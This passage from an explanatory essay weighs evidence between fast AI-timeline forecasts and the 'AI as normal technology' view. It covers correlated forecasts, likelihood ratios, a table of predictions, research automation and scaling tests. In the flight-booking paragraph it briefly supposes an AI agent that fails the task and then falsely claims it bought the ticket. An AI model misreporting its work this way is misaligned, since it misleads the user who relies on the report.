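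Double counting is easiest to miss when it involves other people's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and compute models as independent methods, and call their shared move toward earlier dates a strong signal. But the respondents, bettors and modelers have largely been watching the same curves. A forecaster who has already moved her forecast because of those curves should move it only a little further because others moved theirs. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

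The same caution applies to bad news. Compute, benchmark scores and revenue might all fall short of expectations within a year or two if investors lost confidence and cut spending. Those shortfalls would mostly amount to a single reason to expect a long wait, because they would share a cause.

### Observations that would separate the camps

An observation helps settle the dispute only if the two sides give it different probabilities, and many of the best-known measures don't meet this condition. In 2025, people from both camps jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk, which says AI may match or beat expert humans on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Both sides allowed for that, so a saturated benchmark has a likelihood ratio near 1 between them. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the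 next few years, and were surprised to find none.

At the time, they all thought that AI able to do virtually everything the best humans can would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team only barely agreed. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier, so the two sides now disagree about the near future too. The table combines the project's November 2026 forecast with statements from 2025, including its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

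| Observation | Fast view | Normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the end of 2027 | 35–65% chance that AI already beats top experts at virtually all tasks, if nobody deliberately slows development | much like 2025 |
| AI improving itself in a continuing loop | begins between about 2027 and 2035 | not close, and outside bottlenecks would keep it from leading to superintelligence |
| Simple errands, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website | reliable plausibly by 2030 and probably by 2035 | reliable much later |
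| Jobs that people do better than the best AI | hardly any, more likely than not by 2035 | many until at least 2075 |
| Forecasting elections and other political events | AI could pull well ahead of people | AI doesn't meaningfully beat trained teams of people |

The first row has the earliest deadline. Suppose the fast camp gives a 50% chance that such an AI arrives by the end of 2027, and the normal-technology camp gives 1%, which is an invented figure. Its arrival by then would favour the fast camp by 50 to 1, but a miss would favour the normal-technology camp by only about 2 to 1 (99% against 50%). A miss should somewhat reduce confidence in the fast camp without settling the question. A long pause in development would spoil the test, because the forecast assumes there won't be one.

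Flight booking is a slower test. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still sometimes failed at it at the end of 2029, for example by getting lost on the website and then claiming to have bought the ticket, so such failures would tell us little. Regular failures in 2035 would count heavily against the fast view.

Progress in automating AI research is probably the most useful thing to watch. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect a long wait should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research or completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Anthropic's own estimate of the share that Claude led was 26% in August. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself in a loop. But a rising share could mean that researchers need more automation just to keep up the old pace, so the speed of progress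 matters more than the share.

Reports from people who use AI tools are weak evidence here. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR experiment with early-2025 tools in which experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Programmers may report a speed-up whether or not there is one, so the likelihood ratio of such reports is close to 1.

Independent tests on real tasks are more informative. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes an AI agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. Developing and submitting the app cost $25, and most of the computing was used afterwards to check the app's status. The researchers plan similar tests of AI research automation.

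Other observations would test whether scaling is enough or a new paradigm is needed. Sarma and colleagues propose checking whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train succeed at unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long problems with many steps. If training costs keep growing from GPT-4.5's level at the rate Epoch AI has measured, the first training run at that cost would come around late 2027. Poor results on unfamiliar tasks from such models would be strong evidence that current methods are missing something. Good results should greatly change the forecasts of people who expected scaling to stall, but would hardly change Narayanan and Kapoor's.

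Part of the disagreement between the camps may also be about definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, leaving people to control the AI systems and decide how to use them. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, notes that Narayanan has described a future in which company heads leave most or all of their big decisions to AI, and questions whether such systems could fall far short of AGI. If that future arrived in the 2040s, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel might say that AGI had come a little early, while Narayanan and Kapoor might say that a normal technology had spread at about the usual speed.
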